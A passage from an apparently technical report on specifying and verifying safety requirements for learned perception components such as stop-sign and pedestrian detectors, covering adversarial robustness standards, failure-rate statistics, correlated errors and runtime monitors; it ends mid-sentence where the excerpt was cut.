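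More noise gives a larger radius only if the network can still recognise the image. If doubling σ to 0.5 reduced p to 0.88, the radius would be 0.59, almost the same as before. The problem also gets harder as images get larger. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proposes easing this by splitting each image into two smaller ones and smoothing them separately.

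The exact value of p is also unknown. To show with 99.9% confidence that it is at least 0.99, the system has to run the network on 688 noisy copies of an image and get the same answer every time. At ten images a second, that means nearly 7,000 runs a second. Developers could do this offline on test images, but the guarantee would then apply only to those images and not to the ones the car's camera captures on the road.

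### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

International guidance on these methods, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, has three parts. Part 1 (2021) is an overview. Part 2 (2023) gives a method for choosing and applying formal verification. Part 3, which covers statistical methods, is a draft from December 2025. Voting on the draft has closed, and ISO's project page lists it as under development.

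Part 3 would require developers to specify the disturbances a network should withstand, set a pass mark before the assessment and justify it. The draft measures adversarial robustness as the share of inputs that the network gets wrong when known attack methods can change each input by up to a fixed amount. This measurement takes much less effort than a proof but provides weaker evidence. If known methods cause errors on 5% of images, a better method may cause more, so 5% is only a minimum. The draft states that statistical methods, unlike sound formal ones, give no guarantee.

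It also deals with the rounding problem. Developers who move a network to different hardware should check that the change in arithmetic hasn't taken the network past its thresholds.

None of this determines ε for a stop sign. The draft leaves the thresholds to the developer, who must consider the task and its context. ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests measuring a network's "safe radius" directly, but calls this an emerging discipline. A standard method for measuring resistance to change is useful, but someone still has to decide how much resistance a car needs to be safe.

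### Starting from the attacker

Threat analysis addresses that question by starting instead with the assets that need defending, such as the correct output of the stop-sign function. Under ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), the main standard for cars, engineers list these assets and the ways somebody could compromise them. They rate the harm from negligible to severe, counting financial, operational and privacy damage as well as injury.

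They then trace the paths an attacker could take and rate how feasible each one is. One method scores the time the attack takes, the expertise and equipment it needs, how much the attacker must know about the target and how long they have access to it. Harm and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. For each risk, the manufacturer decides whether to avoid it, reduce it, share it (through insurance, for instance) or accept it. If it decides to reduce the risk, it sets a cybersecurity goal and uses that to derive requirements for particular parts.

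Engineers might compare two attack paths for the stop-sign detector. In the first, somebody alters a sign at the roadside. They need no access to any car and perhaps little knowledge of the detector, since alterations designed for one model often work on another. Every passing car with a similar detector is exposed. In the second, somebody breaks into a car's electronics and changes the images as they pass from the camera to the network. This takes more skill and usually affects fewer cars. Both attacks could cause a fatal crash, but the roadside attack is probably more feasible and therefore needs the stricter requirement.

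This analysis depends on a good list of attacks. NIST, the US standards institute, provides one in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a voluntary taxonomy that classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may know everything about the model, or only see its answers. The taxonomy separates evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to a finished model, from poisoning, in which they tamper with the training data or the model itself. Each kind of attack needs its own requirement, because a detector that resists evasion by stickers may still contain a weakness planted during training.

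It may also be unclear which team is responsible for an altered road sign. The attacker never touches the car, so the cybersecurity team may treat the sign as part of the road environment. The safety team works with ISO 21448, which excludes cybersecurity threats, so it may exclude the sign as an attack. A manufacturer would be wise to explicitly assign altered signs to one of the teams.

### What each form leaves out

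Critics of the bounded form say that real attackers have no reason to keep the size of their changes within ε. A vandal at the roadside worries about cost and getting caught, so a conspicuous sticker that looks like ordinary graffiti may suit them well. Only an attacker with access to the car's electronics could make tiny changes to the image, and that attacker could replace the entire image.

The bounded property also covers only changes to images that engineers have checked, so a proof for ten thousand test images gives no guarantee for the next image on the road. And the property treats all errors alike. The requirement fails if a change makes the detector slightly misplace a sign, even though the car might still have stopped correctly.

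People who prefer the bounded form reply, with good reason, that threat analysis rests on guesses. No accident statistics exist for most attacks on learned components, so "low feasibility" is an expert's opinion. That opinion can go out of date in a day if someone publishes a tool that does what used to take a specialist months. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes practical use of adversarial examples as very likely because so many well-known and pretrained models are freely available for attackers to study. A proof about all changes of up to two steps remains true whatever attackers learn later.

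Threat analysis can also produce vague requirements, such as "The detector shall be resilient to altered signs," which give a tester nothing to measure. Engineers can add a test in which a team plays the attackers, but the system may pass only because the team lacked time or skill.

The two forms can be combined by using a threat analysis to decide which changes to bound. If the analysis finds that vandals can cover up to a tenth of a sign, the requirement could be that the output stays correct after any change, however large, to any tenth of the sign. This would reflect the threat better than a bound on small changes to every pixel. It would also be much harder to prove, and the traffic-sign results suggest that current tools would have difficulty proving it.

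### What laws and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data, pretrained components or confidentiality; inputs designed to cause mistakes; and flaws in the model.

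The Act uses the language of threat analysis here. It specifies no ε or success rate, and the words "where appropriate" leave much to the provider's judgement. Like Article 14 on human oversight, this provision doesn't apply directly to cars.

A draft European standard, prEN 18282, is meant to supply the detail. It comes from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and is titled *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). Providers would describe the system's circumstances, identify its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks, and then choose measures and test them. For adversarial attacks, the draft has separate clauses on the five kinds of measure in Article 15. Its testing requirements cover the acceptance criteria and the assumptions testers make about the attacker's knowledge.

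The draft acknowledges that it does not guarantee resistance to all attacks. It also lets a provider who cannot reasonably apply a technique use another and justify the choice in the technical documentation. This is realistic given the state of the tools, but without firm acceptance criteria, two providers could meet the same standard with very different levels of resistance.

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. A large sticker may not fit that definition. The broader term "model evasion" covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, however large the change. A provider who tested only for small perturbations would therefore miss some of the attacks the draft describes.

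The public enquiry on prEN 18282 ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to Lithuania's standards body. A positive result could lead to publication without the usual formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this shortcut as an exceptional and temporary measure to get AI standards ready for the Act. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version, so any weakness reviewers found could remain in the first edition.

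ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, has a more general baseline for AI security, EN 304 223. Its thirteen principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Developers and operators must analyse threats, including those specific to AI, and developers must have their models tested before release. The standard could help a company organise its security work, but it does not provide a figure to use in a stop-sign requirement.

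Functional safety documents tend to treat attacks as a largely separate matter. AIST's guideline treats AI security as a separate quality from safety. According to BSI, ISO/IEC TS 22440 covers the effects of security threats on safety only in "general considerations". Clause 8.5 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses how to keep people safe despite an attack, but leaves control of the attack itself to others. Its notes add that the properties that resist attack can conflict with those required for functional safety. For example, a robot that locks its controls when it detects possible tampering might keep out an intruder but also prevent an operator from moving it off someone's foot.

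Under clause 8.5, engineers evaluate the net effect of an attack on safety before choosing countermeasures. The camera and the processing before the network may weaken an alteration that works well on a computer, and a supervision function may catch any resulting error. Experiments are needed to determine whether attacks still succeed in a complete vehicle.

### When only the attacker could be hurt

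Clause 8.5 also suggests that engineers analyse who could attack the system and who could be harmed. If "the only possible victims coincide with possible attackers", engineers may in some cases leave out protection.

Leaving resistance to attack out of the requirement is sensible for a hobbyist's bench saw with a camera that stops the blade when a hand comes near. If the owner works alone in a locked room, nobody else can fool the camera or be hurt by the saw. Money spent on resisting patterns designed to fool the camera would do more good elsewhere.

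Suppose the saw is used in a factory, where false stops waste the workers' time. One worker finds a pair of patterned gloves that the camera doesn't recognise as hands, and leaves them in a shared locker. A colleague who doesn't know what the gloves do puts them on. The attacker and the victim are different people, although both belong to the same group of workers. The test therefore works only if engineers apply it to individuals and consider everyone who might enter the room.

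Even a worker who endangers nobody else by fooling the camera may not be choosing freely, because their quota may be impossible to meet otherwise. This problem is an old one in machine safety. Under ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on guards, designers should reduce both the opportunity and the motive for defeating the interlocks. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer should treat a worker fooling a learned safety function as foreseeable misuse, and the best remedy may be fewer false stops.

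The weakness may also cause harm without an attacker. According to the same clause, hardware faults or noise already present in the input may noticeably shift a model's output. Engineers who take the shortcut of dropping protection against attackers still need a requirement that covers such faults and noise.

On public roads the suggestion rarely applies, because the person who alters a stop sign may be miles away when someone else drives past it. Clause 8.5 is therefore defensible for a machine with one user and controlled access, but it is a poor guide for anything that other people can approach.

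### Two requirements for one stop-sign detector

The following requirements are invented examples for a detector like Hawkins's. The bounded form might read:

> For each test image that shows a stop sign within 80 metres, the detector shall report the sign in its correct place for every alteration that changes no colour value by more than 2 steps out of 255. A verification tool shall prove this for at least 60% of the test images. An image without a proof counts as a failure.

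The CIFAR-10 network reached only 66% with the same limit on much smaller images, so 60% is not as low as it looks. For the other 40%, the car must rely on something else, such as a map of junctions. The requirement's main strength is that two laboratories testing the same network with sound tools should largely agree on whether it passes.

A requirement from threat analysis might read:

> The attacker has access to a public stop sign for ten minutes but no access to the car, uses ordinary materials, and knows only what the manufacturer has published. If a competent driver can still recognise the altered sign, the detector and its confirmation logic shall, in at least 99% of approaches, confirm it in time for the car to stop. An independent team shall have eight weeks to try to find an alteration that makes the system miss this target. The manufacturer shall repeat the analysis every year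 and whenever a relevant new attack becomes public.

For any one altered sign, 299 approaches without a miss would give 95% confidence that the system achieves the required 99%, by the same calculation as for drivers. No number of approaches gives such confidence about alterations that the team never tried. The requirement also excludes signs that a driver could not recognise, for example because someone has covered or stolen them. Those signs remain a problem for the map and for other road users.

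A detector could meet either requirement and fail the other. A detector proven to withstand tiny changes to an image may still miss a sign with a single bright sticker, and one that copes with stickers may fail when somebody tampers with the camera's images. For a car on public roads, the threat-based requirement seems the better starting point because anyone can walk up to a sign. The bounded requirement is worth adding if the network is small enough for the verification tools to produce a result.

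## Can a low failure rate be shown for a learned component?

A permitted miss rate is useful only if testing can show that the component meets it. Engineers who set performance targets believe testing can do this if the vehicle's target is first divided into modest rates for its parts. Those who prefer conventional protection doubt it, and the statistics support this doubt when the permitted rate is very low.

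### How many trials a target needs

The statistics are the same as for the tests with drivers. If a component completes n independent trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two.

| Permitted rate | Failure-free test needed | What this takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 encounters (warehouse robot) | 3,000 encounters | Under four months for a robot that meets 10,000 people a year |
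| 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign (Pai's aircraft) | 15,000 signs | 7,500 flights with two signs each |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | Six years for 1,000 robots running 5,000 hours a year each |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 600 years for the same fleet |

In the classic statement of this problem, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody can test software long enough to demonstrate failure rates below about 10⁻⁷ per hour. Combining several programs with modest, measured failure rates doesn't solve the problem, because engineers would have to show that the programs fail independently, which would also take an impractical amount of testing.

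Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

Werling and colleagues avoid such totals by multiplying the miss rates of separate sensors, and Pai does so by combining successive images. Both methods depend on failures being independent across sensors or images.

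### When a sign is hard in every image

Pai's system needs the network to detect a sign in 6 of 12 images. If the network misses the sign in one image in ten at random, the probability that the system misses it is about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Suppose instead that 1% of signs are hard to see, perhaps because the paint has faded, and that the network misses 60% of the images of these signs. Its average miss rate is still 10% if it misses about 9.5% of the images of all other signs. The binomial formula then gives:

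- hard signs: 0.01 × 0.665 = 6.65 × 10⁻³
- other signs: 0.99 × 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.04 × 10⁻³
- all signs: about 6.7 × 10⁻³

This is 33 times the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴, although the network still meets its requirement for single images. With two signs per flight, the system would miss a sign about once every 75 flights. It would meet the target only if hard signs of this kind made up no more than about one sign in 4,400.

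Pai defends the requirements even though successive images are not independent. Pai argues that random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is consistently wrong, so any network that meets requirements based on random behaviour will also meet the safety target. The faded signs are a counterexample, at least if testers check only the miss rate per image. But Pai also says that engineers must verify the component on realistic, dependent data and against every requirement, including the limit on missed signs. This testing would catch the problem, but it would remove most of the saving. Showing directly that the component meets the limit takes 15,000 signs, or 180,000 images at 12 per sign, compared with the 26,393 images that Pai calculates for the image requirement.

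Testers can still learn a lot from the smaller set if they count missed signs as well as missed images. At 12 images per sign, 26,393 images cover about 2,200 signs. The system would probably miss none of these signs if the misses were independent, but about 15 if 1% of signs were hard. Scoring whole encounters therefore seems worthwhile even when there are too few of them to prove that the system meets the target.

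### How misses cluster in practice

The 1% and 60% are invented, but researchers have measured the same effect in video. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, recorded how many frames detectors took to find each of 666 objects after it appeared. If a detector had the same chance of finding every object in every frame, very long delays would be rare. The share of objects still undetected after 100 frames was higher than this assumption predicts for all three detectors:

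| Detector | Expected with a constant chance | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| R-FCN | 5.3% | 10.2% |
| R-FCN with full processing of only one frame in ten | 10.2% | 14.3% |

Mao and colleagues attribute the excess to "hard instances", such as small, blurred or half-hidden objects. Such delays barely change mean average precision, the usual accuracy score. When the researchers deleted the first five detections of every object, the score fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while their own measure of delay rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. The detectors are old, and objects entering a picture are often harder to see than a sign straight ahead, so the size of the effect may be different in a modern car.

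*Tracking the Trackers* (2017) similarly found that as many as 18% of the trajectories in a tracking benchmark had no detection at all. Newer models also repeat their mistakes, at least in reading tasks. In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026), a vision-language model that misread the same piece of text twice gave the same wrong text 98.9% of the time. Independent errors would have matched 45.6% of the time.

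Clustering matters because a vehicle can cope with many short gaps in detection more easily than one long one. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Gap length affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if each gap was short enough.

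Long gaps can also mislead the software that tracks objects between frames. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives the example of a tracker that has been following a car and assigns a 99.9% probability that it exists. The detector then misses the car three times in a row. If misses are independent and happen 5% of the time, that probability should fall to 11%, but if misses tend to persist, it should fall only to 87.5%. In tests on real driving data, allowing for persistent misses improved the standard tracking score by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, perhaps because the trackers already allowed for objects hidden behind others.

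### A stopped car and a runway

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, also relate single-frame misses to accidents, for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. A network detects vehicles in lidar scans ten times a second. The tracker loses the stopped vehicle only after nine consecutive misses, and a crash becomes unavoidable only if the car then fails to brake for about five more frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames.

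They measured the miss rate separately in ordinary and crowded scenes, and used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval:

| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Upper limit | Chance of at least 14 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total but contribute nearly 90% of the calculated risk. The network did slightly better in them than in ordinary scenes. The risk looks high because 67 frames leave so much uncertainty, and more test data might reduce the calculated risk without any change to the network.

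Salay and colleagues concede that treating misses in different frames as independent is reasonable only for typical cars. If the network misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame too. Suppose that one stopped vehicle in 1,000 is a trailer of a kind the network never recognises. These trailers alone give a failure probability of 10⁻³, ten times their result for all scenes together.

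A large number of images can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway detector for a cargo aircraft. Its final test set has 3,488 real images from only nine flights. The developers sensibly avoid splitting images from the same landing between the training and test sets. But if each flight counted as one independent trial, nine without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 28%, whereas the requirement is 10⁻⁴ per approach.

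### Several networks, the same mistakes

Two or three detectors could compensate for each other's misses if they missed different objects. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) examined how strongly the errors of separate image networks correlate. The correlation was hard to get below 0.5, even with different training data and network designs.

If two networks each miss a pedestrian with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is

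p² + ρp(1 − p)

For p = 0.002, this is 4 × 10⁻⁶ when the errors are independent and about 10⁻³ when the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, the second network only halves the risk instead of reducing it by a factor of 500.

The result does not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which measure different physical quantities and may well share fewer errors. But Werling and colleagues' figure of about 10⁻⁵ for three sensors needs evidence that they do. Testers could begin by checking whether one sensor is more likely to miss a pedestrian that another misses. One to three misses per sensor in 1,000 encounters are too few to tell.

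### What driverless mileage can show

Driverless fleets now provide far more evidence than Kalra and Paddock had. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo studied driving with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025 and reported 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries than the human-driver benchmark. The fleet has driven much further since.

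This is good evidence about serious crashes in the places where the cars drove, but deaths are rarer. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths on average in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would more likely than not cover that distance without a death.

Mileage is much weaker evidence about a single component. A crash normally requires several things to go wrong together, and a low crash rate doesn't show which of them is rare. The pedestrian detector may be excellent, or it may miss people whom the lidar detects.

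*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates one of these factors from recorded highway driving. It divides the driving into three speed ranges and gives the probability of a potentially dangerous situation in each:

0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 ≈ 0.20

Only about one serious perception miss in five could therefore lead to a failure of the vehicle, even without another sensor to compensate. The ratio would be different in a city, where people are close to the car more often.

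Fleet results also depend on the software version. If developers retrain the detector, they need a reason to believe that miles driven before the retraining are still valid evidence. Fleet mileage can be used to check whether the system meets its overall target, but the component still needs its own tests.

Developers can get such tests from the road by running the new component in shadow mode, in which it processes real sensor data but doesn't control the car. This lets them collect many encounters without exposing anyone to its mistakes. They still need a reliable way to check whether each output was right, since a pedestrian missed by every sensor wouldn't appear in the records.

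### Starting from prior knowledge

Testing takes less time if engineers can justify some confidence in the component beforehand. Conservative Bayesian inference is a cautious way to use that confidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set it out for software in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

Suppose engineers are 90% sure before testing that a sign detector's miss rate is no more than 2 × 10⁻⁵ per sign, a tenth of the permitted rate. They know nothing else about the rate, so the method assumes the least favourable possibilities. If they are right, the rate is exactly 2 × 10⁻⁵. If they are wrong, it is only just above the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴, where a test is least likely to expose it. After n signs without a miss, the confidence that the detector meets its target is at least

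θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is the initial confidence of 0.9, ε is 2 × 10⁻⁵ and p is 2 × 10⁻⁴. This reaches 95% after about 4,150 signs instead of 15,000. If the engineers were only 50% sure to begin with, they would need about 16,400, more than in an ordinary test.

The calculation still assumes that the test signs are independent and come from the same mix as the signs in use. It also depends heavily on the 90% figure, which is hard to justify for a network whose rules nobody wrote.

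In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) offer their model as a source of such prior knowledge. The model combines the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use, with the network's local robustness. They measure robustness by the proportion of small changes to an input that cause an error. When some failures are tolerable, this is more useful than formal verification, which checks whether any such change can cause an error.

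In simplified form, with invented figures for three groups of sign images:

| Images | Share of use | Errors within the group | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 0.1% | 0.00095 |
| Shaded | 4% | 1% | 0.00040 |
| Faded | 1% | 20% | 0.00200 |

The total, 0.00335, is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input. Faded signs account for 60% of it. In another country where 3% of signs were faded and correspondingly fewer were clear, the total for the same network would rise to about 0.0073.

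The model therefore needs an accurate operational profile and regions small enough that all inputs in a region have the same correct label. Its result is still a rate per input, so engineers who put it into Pai's formula would face the same problem with successive images.

### Keeping track of what the data do not cover

An average also does not show how much evidence there is for each condition. Burton, Herd and Zacchi proposed in 2024 that engineers evaluate safety requirements with subjective logic, a form of probability that records uncertainty separately. According to Pai, they suggest this could also help set targets but do not explain how.

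Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, develop the approach for data from the field. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate record for each. After r correct results and s failures, the record is

- belief that the component works: r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief: s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty: 2 / (r + s + 2)

With a neutral starting point, half of the uncertainty counts as possible failure. A detector that has found all 998 signs in clear weather and all 8 in fog thus has an estimated failure probability of 0.001 in clear weather and 0.1 in fog. If fog occurs 2% of the time, the combined estimate is

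0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.003

Two-thirds of this comes from fog, although the detector has never missed a sign in fog. Pooling all 1,006 results would give an estimate of 0.001 and hide the shortage of fog data.

Herd and colleagues assume that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. Situations defined by weather and light would not separate faded signs from new ones, so the clustering problem would remain. Also defining them by the condition of the paint would help, but every new distinction leaves less data per situation. Their method also needs realistic estimates of how often each situation occurs.

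The runway study has the same need. Its developers used an algorithm that chooses simulated approaches near the boundary between success and failure, then weights the results by how often each distance and angle should occur. They deliberately stopped the algorithm early to show what happens when a component fails its target. The estimated failure rate was 5.8 × 10⁻³ per approach, 58 times the permitted rate. As one remedy, they suggest using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performs better. The estimate holds only if the simulator and the assumed distribution of approaches are realistic.

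*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) argues that nobody can perfectly describe the inputs of a complex system such as an automated car, so any measured failure rate is only a proxy for the real one. It therefore proposes supporting test results with evidence about what causes the errors and how well other functions catch them. Requirements could also limit the number of consecutive errors, which would address the clustering problem directly.

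*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) includes the mismatch between testing and use in its target failure rate. In its example, a stop-sign detector for German roads may fail on no more than 0.2% of images. To show this with 99.99% confidence, the detector must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 representative test images.

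But the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Kläs and colleagues count every use outside the tested conditions as a failure. If 0.05% of use falls outside those conditions, the detector can fail on at most about 0.15% of images within them and still meet its target. They expect the share of use outside the tested conditions to grow as roads and vehicles change, so a detector that passes today may later need a new test. Once that share reaches 0.2%, the assumed failures alone reach the permitted limit, and even a perfect test result cannot show that the detector meets its target.

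## Can a monitor tell when a learned component is wrong?

If testing cannot show that a detector misses few enough people, a monitor that catches most of the misses could reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Conventional protection also needs something to detect the danger before the brakes can act.

Runtime monitors check a learned component while it runs, and they differ in what they measure. A physical-outcome monitor measures danger directly, for example by tracking the distance to an obstacle or the height of an aircraft. An input monitor compares each new image with the training data and raises an alarm if the image differs too much. A confidence monitor reads signals from the model, such as the score it gives an answer or the pattern of activity in its layers.

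If the lights fail in the warehouse, a laser scanner still measures the distance to the nearest worker, but the images go dark, so an input monitor should raise an alarm at once. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a similar lighting failure as its example of a sudden change. It contrasts this with slow changes, such as plants growing around a farm robot, which a monitor can detect only by comparing data over a longer time.

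A network may process an unusually dark image correctly and miss a worker in a bright one, so flagging unusual images does not reliably identify wrong outputs. Checking confidence scores can also miss errors, because a detector scores only the objects it reports, and a person it fails to detect has no score to check.

### How many errors a monitor must catch

Suppose the robot's network misses one person in 1,000 encounters and the warehouse can tolerate one in 100,000. The rate that remains is

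unnoticed misses per encounter = P(miss) × (1 − share of misses caught)

To reduce the miss rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ per encounter, the monitor must catch 99% of the misses. If it catches 90%, one miss in 10,000 encounters gets through, and if it catches half, one in 2,000 does.

The monitor will also stop the robot when nothing is wrong. With 1,000 encounters a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% causes about ten needless stops daily, and a rate of 5% causes about 50. The network makes only one real miss a day, so even at the lower rate, about ten alarms in eleven are false. Engineers can usually catch more errors by making a monitor more sensitive, but this also causes more false alarms, so a requirement should state both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

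The alarm also has to come early enough for someone to act on it. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts whether a test flight will break a safety limit, because the pilot needs time to abort the manoeuvre. Its developers calibrate it on simulated flights.

By the same calculation as for drivers, the monitor would have to catch 299 misses in a row to show with 95% confidence that it catches 99% of them. At one miss per 1,000 encounters, collecting 299 misses takes about 300,000 encounters. Directly demonstrating that the component and monitor together miss only one in 100,000 would take the same number. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports a similar result for two redundant networks. Proving that their errors are sufficiently unrelated takes about as much data as testing the pair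 as a whole.

Developers can collect misses faster by seeking out difficult images, but they then have to show that these misses resemble the ones in ordinary use. The 99% could also be an average, with a much lower rate in some conditions, such as fog. Keeping separate records for each situation, as Herd and colleagues do for detectors, would therefore suit monitors too.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

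*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, under a strict rule that counted a badly placed bounding box as an error.

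They compared three simple monitors. One used the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it was inside the approach area for which they had designed the detector. An input monitor checked four properties of the image, including brightness and saturation, against their range in the training data. The last compared the network's internal signals with those from correct detections. The published results give each outcome as a share of all images. Dividing by the number of wrong and correct images gives the rates that a requirement would need:

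| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Input | 20% | 19% |
| Internal signals | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would reject equal shares of wrong and correct results, and the input monitor did barely better. Even all three monitors together missed more than half of the errors. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the operating-conditions monitor, because a landing system should refuse to work outside its approach area even when the network is right. Dario and colleagues also chose simple methods to illustrate their framework, but they still conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

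They then degraded the images with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. With moderate defocus blur, the network was wrong on 42% of images, and the input monitor caught every error only because it rejected every image. Rejecting everything may be right for a camera that has lost focus, but it doesn't show that the monitor can tell correct results from wrong ones. In light fog, it rejected 37% of the wrong results and 41% of the correct ones.

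The best recent evidence on monitoring person detection, rather than runway detection, comes from Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026). *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* tested whether a monitor could detect when YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, had missed at least one person in a photograph. The test set was 2,693 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes.

Three established methods for finding unusual inputs scored between 52 and 54 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. They did poorly because they measure how unusual an image is, and the photographs, including those with the missed people, were much like the training data.

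Zimmermann and colleagues trained their own monitor on examples of the detector's successes and failures. It compares the detector's internal signals with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model, and treats disagreement as a warning. The monitor scored 93 on the same scale. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the share of people missed in the images the monitor accepted fell from 35.7% to 15.5%.

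The improvement cuts the miss rate by a little over half, but the warehouse needs a hundredfold reduction. The starting rate is high partly because COCO contains many crowded scenes and small figures, so the result does not apply directly to a worker in front of a robot. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues for a more relevant standard, that a monitor should ideally intervene only when a misperception is hazardous.

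The trained monitor also did less well on images unlike its training images. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people missed fell only from 33.9% to 28.6%. On sketches, two of the three methods that detect unusual inputs beat it. Such methods can therefore be useful when conditions change, but a good score for detecting unusual images should not count as evidence that a monitor detects errors.

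### Trials of physical-outcome monitors

Monitors that check physical outcomes have the better record, partly because their task is easier. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports September 2024 trials on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The monitor repeatedly calculates whether the aircraft could still turn back safely if it started the turn now. As the margin shrinks, the system uses a method based on barrier functions to gradually blend the pilot's commands with those for the turn.

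Over five flights and 14 test points, the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and in others it had to keep out of a closed area of airspace. It stayed inside these boundaries every time. The force on the pilot exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's real response was more complicated than the monitor's simplified model. The system also intervened rather early near the lower height limit, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against it.

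Fourteen successes are good evidence that the method works on a real aircraft, but weak evidence that it rarely fails. Even if the test points had been random trials, they would show with 95% confidence only that the monitor succeeds at least 81% of the time. The monitor supervised a human in these flights, but it should work much the same way with a learned controller, since it depends on the aircraft's motion and the command, whatever the command's source.

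Learned controllers have flown the same aircraft in mock dogfights. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) release *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that, according to the US defence research agency DARPA, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. This reflects well on the controllers, but the dogfights did not test the cut-off because the pilots never needed it. The aircraft's automatic safety trip system had a clearer benefit. AFRL reports that it let engineers update the AI and fly it again within hours.

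A monitor can also partly make up for a weak controller. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned drone controller completed 7 of 36 attempts at one type of mission on its own, and 19 of 36 with a shield that enforced rules on clearance and altitude. The gain did not depend on the shield's uncertainty rule, which the researchers had switched off. Across all mission types, the clearance rule was active for an average of about 13 seconds per mission.

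For cars, *Perception Simplex* (2022) pairs a learned obstacle detector with a conventional lidar algorithm whose limits engineers can calculate. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, give the condition for guaranteed detection as

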